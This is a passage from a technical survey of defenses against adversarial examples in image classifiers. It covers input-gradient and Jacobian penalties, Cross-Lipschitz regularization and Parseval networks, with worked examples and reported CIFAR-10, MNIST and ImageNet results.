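where the star marks the dual norm of the norm that limits the attacker. The dual of the max norm is the L1 norm and vice versa, and the L2 norm is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use this result to choose a penalty. A defender who expects max-norm attacks should penalize the L1 norm of the input gradient, and one who expects L2 attacks should penalize its L2 norm.

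Suppose an image has three pixels and the input gradient is (1, −2, 2). Its L1 norm is 5, its L2 norm is 3 and its max norm is 2. The attacks below use ε = 0.1.

| Norm with a limit of 0.1 | Best change | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| L2 norm | (0.033, −0.067, 0.067) | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| L1 norm | (0, −0.1, 0) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

The max-norm attack raises the loss most here only because its limit allows a larger change. That change has an L2 length of 0.17, and an L2 attack of the same length would raise the loss by 0.52.

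An L2 penalty treats the gradients (3, 0, 0) and (1, −2, 2) alike because they have the same L2 norm. But a max-norm attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 gains 0.3 from the first and 0.5 from the second. An L1 penalty is larger for the second, so it favors gradients concentrated on a few pixels.

The formula contains the norm itself, while double backpropagation uses its square. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) derives the square from a different attacker, who can make changes of any size r but has r²/(2c) subtracted from the gain. To first order, the attacker's net gain is r‖∇ₓ loss‖* − r²/(2c), which is largest at r = c‖∇ₓ loss‖*, where it equals c/2 times the squared norm. The squared penalty pushes hardest on examples with steep gradients and hardly at all on those with shallow ones, whereas the plain norm pushes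 equally hard on both.

### The equivalence with adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the clean loss and the loss after an FGSM attack. If one replaces the attacked loss with its first-order approximation, the average becomes

clean loss + (ε/2)‖∇ₓ loss‖₁.

In the three-pixel example, an attack raises the loss from 0.7 to about 1.2. The average of the clean and attacked losses is about 0.95, or 0.7 plus 0.05 times the gradient's L1 norm of 5. For small ε, FGSM training on this average is therefore equivalent to an L1 penalty on the input gradient with weight ε/2, and training on L2 attacks is equivalent to an L2 penalty. For larger changes to the input, adversarial training and the gradient penalty can differ because of the error in the first-order approximation.

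Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of a network with six convolutional layers, using L1 and L2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training with max-norm and L2 attacks, and seven-step PGD training, each at various strengths. They then attacked all the networks with PGD. After they rescaled the strengths to account for the different norms, the curves for penalties and one-step adversarial training nearly coincided. A network's average gradient norm almost determined its vulnerability, regardless of the training method. All the methods, including PGD training, gave about the same robustness for a given clean accuracy.

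The choice between L1 and L2 penalties made almost no difference. Across the trained networks, the average L1 norm of the gradient was nearly proportional to the average L2 norm, so lowering one also lowered the other. Apparently the average gradient had much the same shape in all of these networks, since gradients of different shapes, such as (3, 0, 0) and (1, −2, 2), can have the same L2 norm but different L1 norms.

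The attack in this experiment could change each pixel by only 0.005, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. A first-order approximation is most accurate for such small changes. The results are therefore good evidence that gradient norms explain vulnerability to tiny perturbations, but they don't show that a gradient penalty matches PGD training at 8/255.

### Larger images, larger gradients

The dual-norm formula also shows why the size of the image might matter. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that an attacker's effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of pixels d, if the typical weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this. Standard initialization gives each weight of a unit with d inputs a typical size of about 1/√d, so that the unit's output has the same spread whatever d is. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε then changes the sum by about

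ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

At initialization, the L1 norm of the input gradient provably grows with the number of pixels in nearly all feedforward ReLU networks, whether fully connected or convolutional. The norm hardly depends on the architecture. A deeper or wider network has more paths from each pixel to the output, but the initialization makes the weights on those paths smaller, and the two effects cancel.

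The proof does not cover trained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Going from 32 to 256 multiplies the number of pixels by 64, so the theory predicts an L1 norm eight times as large. After training, the norm grew with the square root of the number of pixels, as predicted, and vulnerability grew with it, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. The attacks were again tiny, changing each pixel by at most 0.0008, about a fifth of a single brightness step.

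The enlarged images do not require larger gradients. When an image goes from 32 to 64 pixels a side, each original pixel appears four times. A network could give each copy a quarter of the original weight, which would leave the L1 norm unchanged. This may explain why Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging digits did not make a linear classifier easier to fool. The convolutional networks did not learn this on their own, but PGD training pushed them toward it. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the PGD training stronger, the dependence on image size almost disappeared, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. They did not repeat this experiment with a gradient penalty, but the equivalence suggests a similar result for attacks this small.

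Their measurements also revealed a weakness of any method that lowers gradients only at the training examples. As training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap widened with √d. This suggests that gradient descent sometimes makes a network flatter at its training points than elsewhere. Varga and colleagues had concluded from experiments on real and synthetic tasks that gradient descent does not find networks that are flat at the training points but steep elsewhere.

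### Transferred and direct attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). On each dataset they trained the same small convolutional network in four ways: without a defense, with defensive distillation, with adversarial training on FGSM examples of size 0.3, and with the gradient penalty. They then made adversarial examples against each network and tested them on all four.

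They chose the penalty weight λ using validation images. Among the values that kept at least 97% of normal clean accuracy, they took the one with the highest accuracy on FGSM examples made for other networks. This tuned the defense for transfer attacks and did not account for direct attacks.

The penalized networks did very well on transferred FGSM examples. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, the size used in training, but the penalty was generally better for larger ones. The pattern was similar for a targeted version of FGSM, which moves the pixels toward a chosen wrong class, such as the next digit. On SVHN, a network trained with both defenses was the most robust to direct attacks and to examples transferred from ordinary networks.

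Adversarial examples made on the penalized networks, however, fooled all the networks about equally well, including the penalized networks themselves and the one with both defenses. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that their networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the network's gradients. They suggested that gradient penalties might be useful for creating examples that transfer well. An attacker could train a penalized network on similar data and use its adversarial examples against the defended one, so the strong transfer results depend on the attacker using a different kind of network. Ross (2018) later summarized the experiments more favorably in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, claiming robustness to both white-box and transferred attacks comparable to or better than that of adversarial training.

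Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, measured the penalty's weakness to white-box attacks with a ten-step version of FGSM. On MNIST, the penalized network classified 87.9% of images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, compared with 22.5% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy fell to 19.9% at 0.2 and to zero at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 2.6% at the smallest perturbation tested. The researchers were promoting a rival penalty, and a different λ might have given better results.

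Their alternative penalizes the gradient of the highest wrong score minus the correct score, instead of the gradient of the loss. This gradient does not vanish when the network becomes confident, whereas the loss gradient does, which weakens the ordinary penalty. Robust accuracy rose to 52.6% on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.2 and to 50.1% on CIFAR-10 at the smallest perturbation size. This supports the explanation that penalizing the loss gradient constrains the scores too little at confident examples, although the attack used ten steps, which makes it fairly weak.

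### Do the mistakes look reasonable to people?

Ross and Doshi-Velez also argued that a penalized network's adversarial examples are qualitatively different, because the changes make an image look more like the target class. To test this, they showed 30 altered images to each of 11 people and asked for the most plausible and second most plausible label for each image. The MNIST images came from a saliency-map attack, which changes one or two pixels at a time, selected using the Jacobian, until the network predicts the target class. The SVHN images came from a targeted FGSM attack repeated over many steps.

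| Share of answers | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: people chose the target | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: people chose the target | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person listed the target among the two labels or found the image unrecognizable. The difference in reasonable mistakes between the penalized and ordinary networks had p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. On MNIST, people took 16.4% of the penalized network's examples for the target digit, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. Ross and Doshi-Velez gave no p-value for this more striking difference.

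The study did not include an adversarially trained network, so it cannot show that the effect is specific to gradient penalties. It also used a variant of the penalty and a shorter training run than the accuracy tests. Both attacks continue until they succeed or reach a limit, so they tend to alter images more when the network is harder to fool. The results fit the view that the penalty increased the distance to the decision boundary, but people chose the target for less than a fifth of the penalized network's MNIST examples.

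### Replacing the second derivative with a second image

DataGrad, a method from Ororbia and colleagues, avoids second derivatives by comparing ordinary gradients at two nearby images. It first computes the loss gradients with respect to the pixels and the weights at the original image x. For an L1 penalty, it then moves every pixel by a small amount φ in the direction of its derivative's sign, which gives an FGSM example x̂. A second forward and backward pass gives the weight gradient at x̂. Subtracting the weight gradient at x and dividing by φ gives an estimate of the penalty's derivative.

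With penalty weight λ, the whole update uses

(1 − λ/φ) · weight gradient at x + (λ/φ) · weight gradient at x̂.

This is adversarial training on a weighted mixture of clean and attacked images. With λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, clean images get a weight of 0.9 and attacked images get 0.1. Setting λ to half of φ gives equal weights, which matches the ε/2 in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula.

Ororbia and colleagues compared DataGrad with a penalty on the L1 norm of the weights. They tested each network in the table on FGSM examples made from its own gradients.

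| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.05 per pixel | Robust accuracy, 0.1 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.0% | 49.1% | 10.8% |
| L1 penalty on weights | 98.4% | 71.7% | 30.1% |
| DataGrad, L1 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.7% |

They also tried stronger weight penalties against examples made on the unpenalized network. At 0.1 per pixel, the best weight-penalized network reached 74.4%, and DataGrad reached 94.3%. Gu and Rigazio had not reported whether their contractive penalty did better than stronger weight decay. In this experiment, penalizing the input gradient worked better than penalizing the weights. But the attacks had only one step, and DataGrad trains on examples from the same attack, so the figures probably overstate its advantage.

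The squared L2 version of DataGrad hardly helped, reaching at most 20% in the same transfer test. It moves the image by a multiple of the gradient itself, so when the gradient is small, the second image is almost identical to the first and the penalty is very small.

Finlay and Oberman avoided this problem by normalizing the direction. They divide the input gradient by its L2 norm to obtain a direction d of length 1, move the image a distance h along it and use

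((loss at x + hd − loss at x) / h)²

as the penalty. For the gradient (1, −2, 2) and h = 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.03. Dividing by h gives 3, the L2 norm, and squaring gives 9. For max-norm attacks, they use the signs of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of pixels, which gives a scaled version of the L1 norm.

The program treats d as a constant when it computes the derivatives with respect to the weights, so it needs only two ordinary backward passes. To first order, this does not affect the result. Because d has a fixed length, any small change in it is perpendicular to d, and so does not alter its dot product with a gradient that points the same way. On networks for CIFAR-10, the method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. Its approximation error also adds a mild penalty on curvature, which double backpropagation lacks.

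Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the closest adversarial example any of them found for each image. On CIFAR-10, the penalized network that best resisted max-norm attacks had a clean accuracy of 91.0% and a robust accuracy of 41.3% at 8/255. Adversarial training with seven-step PGD at 8/255 gave a clean accuracy of 83.7% and a robust accuracy of 54.0%. That is nearly 13 percentage points more robust than the penalized network, although Finlay and Oberman describe the difference as about five. The penalized network took 5.2 hours to train, and the adversarially trained one took 12.1.

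With less computation needed, Finlay and Oberman could train on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, on four consumer graphics cards. In the following table, a prediction counts as correct if the right class has one of the five highest scores.

| Penalty weight λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Average L2 distance to an adversarial example | Training hours |
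|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 9.8% | 1.1% | 0.55 | 20.3 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 29.4% | 2.5% | 1.14 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 89.7% | 47.2% | 4.1% | 1.75 | 33.9 |

The stronger penalty tripled the average distance to an adversarial example and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, though, an L2 distance of 1.75 is little more than one brightness step per value if the attacker spreads it evenly. The penalized networks failed on almost every image under max-norm attacks of size 8/255, but their training used an L2 penalty and was not designed for such attacks. Finlay and Oberman did not train an ImageNet network with multi-step adversarial training for comparison because it would have taken too long. Researchers later returned to gradient-norm penalties on ImageNet with vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches.

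## What changes when the whole Jacobian is penalized?

Double backpropagation penalizes the gradient of the loss, which is a weighted sum of the rows of the scores' Jacobian. Large rows can add little to this penalty if they cancel in the sum or have small weights. A penalty on the whole Jacobian applies to every row.

### One weighted sum of the rows

Let zₖ be the score of class k and pₖ its probability after softmax. If c is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

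−log p_c = −z_c + log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The derivative of the last term with respect to zₖ is pₖ. The term −z_c adds −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. By the chain rule, the input gradient is therefore

∇ₓ loss = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇ₓzₖ = Jᵀ(p − y),

where J is the Jacobian of the scores and y is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first is correct. The weights in the sum are then −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Suppose also that raising one pixel has no effect on the first score, raises the second by 4 per unit and lowers the third by 4. The pixel's two contributions cancel, so the input gradient there is zero and double backpropagation does not penalize it. Yet raising the pixel by about 0.17 makes the second class win. The pixel adds 4² + 4² = 32 to the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

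The weights also shrink as the network becomes confident, so double backpropagation does little to reduce a large Jacobian at confident examples. A Jacobian penalty isn't weighted by the probabilities, so it stays at full strength there.

Scaling up all the scores is a shortcut that can lower the loss gradient, but it raises the Jacobian penalty. Scaling them down lowers the Jacobian penalty without moving the decision boundary. Only the cross-entropy loss counteracts this, because it favors large gaps between scores.

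### Estimating the norm with one backward pass

Gu and Rigazio penalized each layer separately because computing the exact penalty on the whole network's Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 per image on ImageNet-1k. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) estimates the norm of the whole Jacobian from a single backward pass.

For each image, they draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry per class and every direction equally likely. They multiply each score by its entry in v and backpropagate the sum to the pixels. The squared length of the resulting gradient, times the number of classes C, is the estimate. They then differentiate this estimate with respect to the weights, as in double backpropagation.

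The estimate is right on average. The squared length of Σₖ vₖ∇zₖ contains a term vₖ²‖∇zₖ‖² for each class and a cross term for each pair of classes. The cross terms average to zero because each entry of v is as likely to be positive as negative. The squared entries add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/C. Multiplying the average squared length by C gives the sum of the squared row lengths.

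If two classes have score gradients (3, 0) and (1, 2), the true squared norm of the Jacobian is 9 + 5 = 14. Four possible draws give the following estimates.

| Random vector v | Backpropagated gradient | Squared length | Estimate (times 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 9 | 18 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 5 | 10 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (2.83, 1.41) | 10 | 20 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1.41, 1.41) | 4 | 8 |

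The first two vectors are perpendicular, and their estimates average 14. The estimates for the last two also average 14. Any perpendicular pair gives the same average, so the average over all directions is 14.

Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of an estimate from one draw is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the standard deviation can be as large as 1.2 times the true value, but averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces it to about 12%. The bound stays below 2 for any number of classes, so ImageNet needs hardly more draws than CIFAR-10. On MNIST, one draw per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training took 1.3 times as long as usual, and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10. The paper's formula for averaging several draws omits the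 factor C, but its algorithm includes it.

Varga and colleagues had already used this projection to improve clean accuracy, and found it no worse than the full penalty on a small MNIST training set. Penalizing the Jacobian of the scores also worked slightly better than penalizing the Jacobian of the probabilities, probably because probabilities hardly change when a network is confident, so their Jacobian shrinks along with the loss gradient.

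The estimated Jacobian penalty requires about the same computation as double backpropagation, which also sends one vector, p − y, back through the network. The random vectors used for the Jacobian estimate cover all combinations of scores over the course of training, and their length does not depend on the network's confidence.

### A penalty added after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes used the exact Jacobian and limited the extra computation by adding the penalty only in a second phase, after ordinary training. Developers can therefore also apply it to an existing network. On MNIST, this two-phase approach worked slightly better than using the penalty from the start, with a clean accuracy of 98.44% instead of 98.35% and a slightly greater distance to adversarial examples.

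They attacked their networks with DeepFool. The table gives the average ratio of the L2 length of each successful change to the L2 length of the image. Hein and Andriushchenko's Cross-Lipschitz penalty acts on differences between the score gradients.

| Defense | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
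| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.4% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty increased the distance by two thirds on MNIST and nearly tripled it on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy rose slightly. On CIFAR-100, the distance rose from 0.61% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.2%. The penalized networks were also more accurate under FGSM than the networks with rival defenses.

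These distances are still small. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has an L2 length of 27.7, and 3.42% of that is 0.95, a little over half the length of a change of 8/255 in every value. DeepFool relies on the tangent estimate that the penalty is meant to improve, and a stronger attack might find closer examples. The adversarial training was also a weak baseline. It barely changed the distance on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, training with half of each batch perturbed produced a network that was easier to fool than the undefended one.

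Penalizing the Jacobian of an earlier layer helped less. On MNIST, the distance was 28.2% for the second-to-last layer and 23.2% for the one before it. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest that the later, unpenalized layers compensate by becoming steeper.

A stronger penalty did not always help. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the distance to 4.83% at 86.3% clean accuracy, but at λ = 5 the distance fell to 4.60% and accuracy to 81.5%. This may be because the penalty shrinks the margins as well as the gradients. On MNIST, it reduced the average Jacobian norm by a factor of 4.4 but increased the distance by a factor of only 1.7. If the distance is roughly the margin divided by the gradient, the margins must have shrunk by a factor of about 2.7, so much of the reduction in the Jacobian probably came from scaling down the scores.

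The Jacobian penalty did worse than the input-gradient penalty in one test, the saliency-map attack on MNIST, which changes one pixel at a time. Jakubovitz and Giryes say this is because their penalty is suited to small L2 changes spread over many pixels. But the input-gradient penalty also uses an L2 norm, so their explanation does not account for the difference.

### Random noise and the worst direction

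The Frobenius norm measures how a network responds to random noise. A change of L2 length r in a random direction moves the scores by about r‖J‖/√d, where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm and d is the number of input values. An attacker who chooses the direction can move the scores by r times the spectral norm.

With ten classes, the Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values. Their squares sum to the squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖², so the largest singular value is at least ‖J‖/√10. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, a change in the most sensitive direction moves the scores at least √(3,072/10) ≈ 17.5 times as far as noise of the same length. This holds for every ten-class network, penalized or not, as long as the changes are small. Good accuracy under noise is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy under attack.

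Two Jacobians with the same Frobenius norm can also differ in their worst direction. Ten singular values of 1 give a Frobenius norm of 3.16, and so do one singular value of 3.16 and nine zeros. Noise moves the scores equally far in both cases, but an attacker can move them 3.16 times as far in the second. The squared Frobenius penalty is the same for both, but its slope is steepest along the largest singular value, so gradient descent shrinks that one fastest. Jakubovitz and Giryes mention the spectral norm as an alternative that would take more computation. Computing it means finding the largest singular value, which requires several forward and backward passes through the network.

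Hoffman and colleagues tested their networks against noise and attacks. They chose λ = 0.01 for its clean accuracy and robustness to noise on MNIST, and kept the same value for CIFAR-10. The trained networks had very different Jacobian norms.

| Training | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
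| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

Weight decay reduced the Jacobian norm by a factor of seven on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. The Jacobian penalty made the norm several times smaller still, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 percentage points. Dropout gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the largest Jacobian, so a network does not need a small Jacobian to classify unmodified images well.

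On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty protected against random noise better than weight decay or dropout. The adversarial attacks were FGSM, PGD (limited to 32/255 per pixel on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10), and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimization to search for the closest adversarial example. Carlini-Wagner found the closest examples, followed by PGD and then FGSM. Hoffman and colleagues show most results as curves, but they report that the penalty can typically double the distance to an adversarial example without much loss of clean accuracy.

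On MNIST, the penalty also did better than adversarial training under both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. However, the adversarial training used single FGSM steps of at most 0.01 per pixel, less than a tenth of PGD's limit in the test. This comparison did not test the multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues.

In preliminary ImageNet experiments, with one training run per setting, the Jacobian penalty helped against attacks but not visibly against noise. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that the network already resisted noise well enough. A loss-gradient penalty has since done well in a much harder test on ImageNet. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) applied an L1 version to a vision transformer and measured 51.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, compared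 with 56.1% for adversarial training. The Jacobian penalty's advantage in the small experiments therefore does not show that it is the better penalty for large modern networks.

### Penalizing differences between classes

A Jacobian penalty also restricts changes that do no harm. If a pixel raises all the scores by the same amount, neither the probabilities nor the prediction change, but the Frobenius norm grows. Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this by penalizing only differences between score gradients:

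(1/K²) Σₗ Σₘ ‖∇zₗ − ∇zₘ‖²,

averaged over the training examples, where l and m run over all K classes. This is their Cross-Lipschitz penalty. Expanding the squares shows that it equals 2/K times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after subtracting the average row from every row. For the gradients (3, 0) and (1, 2), the average row is (2, 1). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose squared lengths add up to 4, compared with 14 for the full Jacobian.

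Jakubovitz and Giryes counted K(K − 1)/2 differences between pairs of rows, and found the penalty on them too slow to compute for 100 classes. Subtracting the average row from each row gives the same penalty with only K gradients. The two penalties are so similar that the Jacobian penalty's lead in the DeepFool table is puzzling. It may come from the choice of λ, or from Jakubovitz and Giryes penalizing the norm itself rather than its square.

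The penalty follows from Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, which divides the margin by the steepest gradient of the score difference in a ball around the input. Their proof follows the straight line from the original image to the altered one. Each small step along the line changes the score difference by at most the length of the step times the steepest gradient in the ball, and the total change is the sum of these small changes. The prediction can't change until the total is at least as large as the margin.

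A larger ball lets the proof cover larger changes, but the gradient bound may also be larger. Suppose the margin is 6, and the gradient is at most 2 within a radius of 1 and at most 4 within a radius of 2. The smaller ball gives 6/2 = 3, but the proof covers only changes inside the ball, so the guarantee is 1. The larger ball gives 6/4 = 1.5, which is within its radius, so the guarantee rises to 1.5. Hein and Andriushchenko search for the best radius for each image.

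They can bound the steepest gradient for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU. Within a ball of radius R, the sum that enters a hidden unit can change by at most R times the length of the unit's weight vector. This limits the slope of the unit's activation function, and combining the limits for all pairs of units gives a bound on the gradient. With more layers, the bound quickly requires too much computation.

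The local guarantee was always larger than the one from global constants. On MNIST it was about 1.5 times as large for networks trained without regularization or with weight decay, and nearly five times as large for those trained with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. This suggests that the penalty flattens the network much more near the data than elsewhere, which Hein and Andriushchenko consider the right behavior for a robust classifier.

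To find an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, they ran an attack that solves the tangent problem exactly under an L2 norm, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. On MNIST, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty increased both the guaranteed distance and the distance the attack needed, at a similar or better clean accuracy. For one test image of a 1, the attack needed an L2 change of 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. The altered image for the Cross-Lipschitz network looked like something between a 1 and an 8.

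The results on other data were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees of the one-layer networks did not clearly improve. On German traffic signs, dropout resisted the attack about as well as the penalty and classified clean images better. A 32-layer residual network benefited from the penalty on CIFAR-10, where the attack needed changes two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout. However, its clean accuracy was slightly lower, training took ten times as long, and Hein and Andriushchenko had no guarantee for a network that deep.

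### Robots with noisy cameras

*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies such a penalty in robotics. It fine-tunes vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's next movement from camera images and a written instruction. The aim is to keep the robot working when its camera shifts, the lighting changes or an object blocks part of the view. The paper does not consider an attacker who picks the worst possible change. Its analysis bounds the loss in performance by a term that grows with the policy's Jacobian times the size of the observation error, because a wrong movement also changes what the robot sees next.

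Zhang and colleagues use the term Jacobian regularization for the squared gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the observation s, where π(a|s) is the probability of the chosen action a. If the model picks actions by softmax, this is the squared gradient of a cross-entropy loss with the chosen action as the label. The penalty is therefore a form of double backpropagation and weakens when the model is confident. They also cap the penalty. Above the cap it is constant, so it does not flatten the model at the examples where the gradient is largest.

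In simulated manipulation tasks with five kinds of image disturbance, the robot succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% for RIPT-VLA, a similar fine-tuning method without the Jacobian penalty. The new method also penalizes abrupt changes in the policy between updates, so the Jacobian term may account for only part of this small gain. The robot succeeded only 42.1% of the time when the image was shifted. Shifting or rotating an image changes many pixels by large amounts, and a derivative at the original image is of little use for predicting the policy's output that far away.

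## How do Parseval networks limit the sensitivity of every layer?

Penalties on gradients and Jacobians constrain the network only at the training images, so it can still be steep elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues suggested bounding each layer's gain through its weights instead, but did not try it. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) turned this suggestion into a training method that aims to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1, so that the product of the layers' bounds does not become huge.

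Their argument starts from an inequality:

average adversarial loss ≤ average clean loss + λΛε.

Here ε is the largest change the attacker may make to the input, Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the scores. A change of size ε in the input moves the scores by at most Λε, which moves the loss by at most λΛε. This bound holds for every image, so it also holds on average.

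For cross-entropy and L2 distances, λ is at most √2. If Λ is 1 and the attacker can make changes of length 0.5, the loss can rise by at most 0.71. With the bound of about 790,000 that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, the same formula gives a limit of about 560,000, which is too high to be useful.

The inequality holds for changes of any size, unlike the estimate based on the input gradient. However, a small Λ does not help if the clean loss is high, so the network has to separate the classes without stretching distances. A network that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is immune to attack, but its loss on ten equally common classes is at least log 10, or about 2.3.

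### Keeping the rows orthonormal

The gain of a linear layer is the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of its weight matrix W. Cisse and colleagues considered this value impractical to compute during training, so they kept the rows of W orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. All the singular values of W are then 1. Such matrices are known as Parseval tight frames, which gave the networks their name.

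Limiting the length of each row of weights would not be enough. If 100 units had the same row, of length 1, an input change of length 1 in the direction of that row would change each unit's output by 1. The layer's output vector would move by a distance of 10.

A layer with orthonormal rows also preserves the length of changes within the span of its rows, and discards only the part of a change that is perpendicular to all of them. Weight decay and the contractive penalty, by contrast, shrink the weights in general, which can reduce the margins along with the gradients.

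To keep the rows orthonormal, one could add the penalty

(β/2)‖WWᵀ − I‖²

for each layer, where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength. Minimizing this fully after every training step would take too long, so Cisse and colleagues make a single correction after each ordinary update:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction leaves the singular vectors of W alone and changes each singular value σ to

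σ + βσ(1 − σ²).

Values above 1 fall and values below 1 rise. With β = 0.25, which is far larger than the values used in practice, the first corrections have the following effect.

| Corrections made | Singular value starting at 1.2 | Singular value starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.068 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 1.030 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 1.015 | 0.780 |

Cisse and colleagues used validation images to choose β = 0.0003 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and β = 0.0001 for SVHN. With β = 0.0003, one correction reduces a singular value of 1.2 to only 1.1998. When a singular value is near 1, halving its distance from 1 takes about 1,200 corrections, or roughly three passes through the CIFAR training images.

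The method encourages orthonormal rows but doesn't enforce them, because the ordinary updates can push the singular value back up. At the initial learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring momentum, a steady gradient of 0.001 in that direction would hold the singular value at about 1.14.

Cisse and colleagues corrected only a random 30% of the rows at each step to save time, but the correction still worked fairly well. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the singular values were tightly concentrated around 1. Ordinary training spread them widely, and weight decay pushed many of them toward zero.

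The Parseval network also used far more of its capacity than an adversarially trained network did. In the fourth hidden layer, accounting for 99% of the variance in the outputs took 56% of the dimensions in the Parseval network and 0.4% in the adversarially trained one. Cisse and colleagues inferred that the two methods make a network robust in different ways.

### Convolutions and residual connections

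A convolution applies its filters to overlapping windows of the input. With one-dimensional filters of width 2k + 1, each input value appears in up to 2k + 1 windows, so copying the input into all these windows can increase its Euclidean norm by a factor of √(2k + 1). Cisse and colleagues therefore write the filters as the rows of a matrix, keep those rows orthonormal and multiply the layer's output by (2k + 1)^(−1/2).

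With 3 × 3 filters on an image, a pixel can appear in nine windows, so the same argument requires dividing by 3. This can be too cautious, because a filter that copies the central pixel already has a gain of 1, and dividing by 3 reduces it to a third. The bound still holds, but the smaller gain can also shrink the margins.

Residual networks need a further change. Each block of such a network adds its input x to a processed version f(x). Even if f has a gain of 1, the sum can have a gain of 2, and twelve blocks in a row could amplify a change 4,096 times. A Parseval network uses a weighted average,

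αx + (1 − α)f(x),

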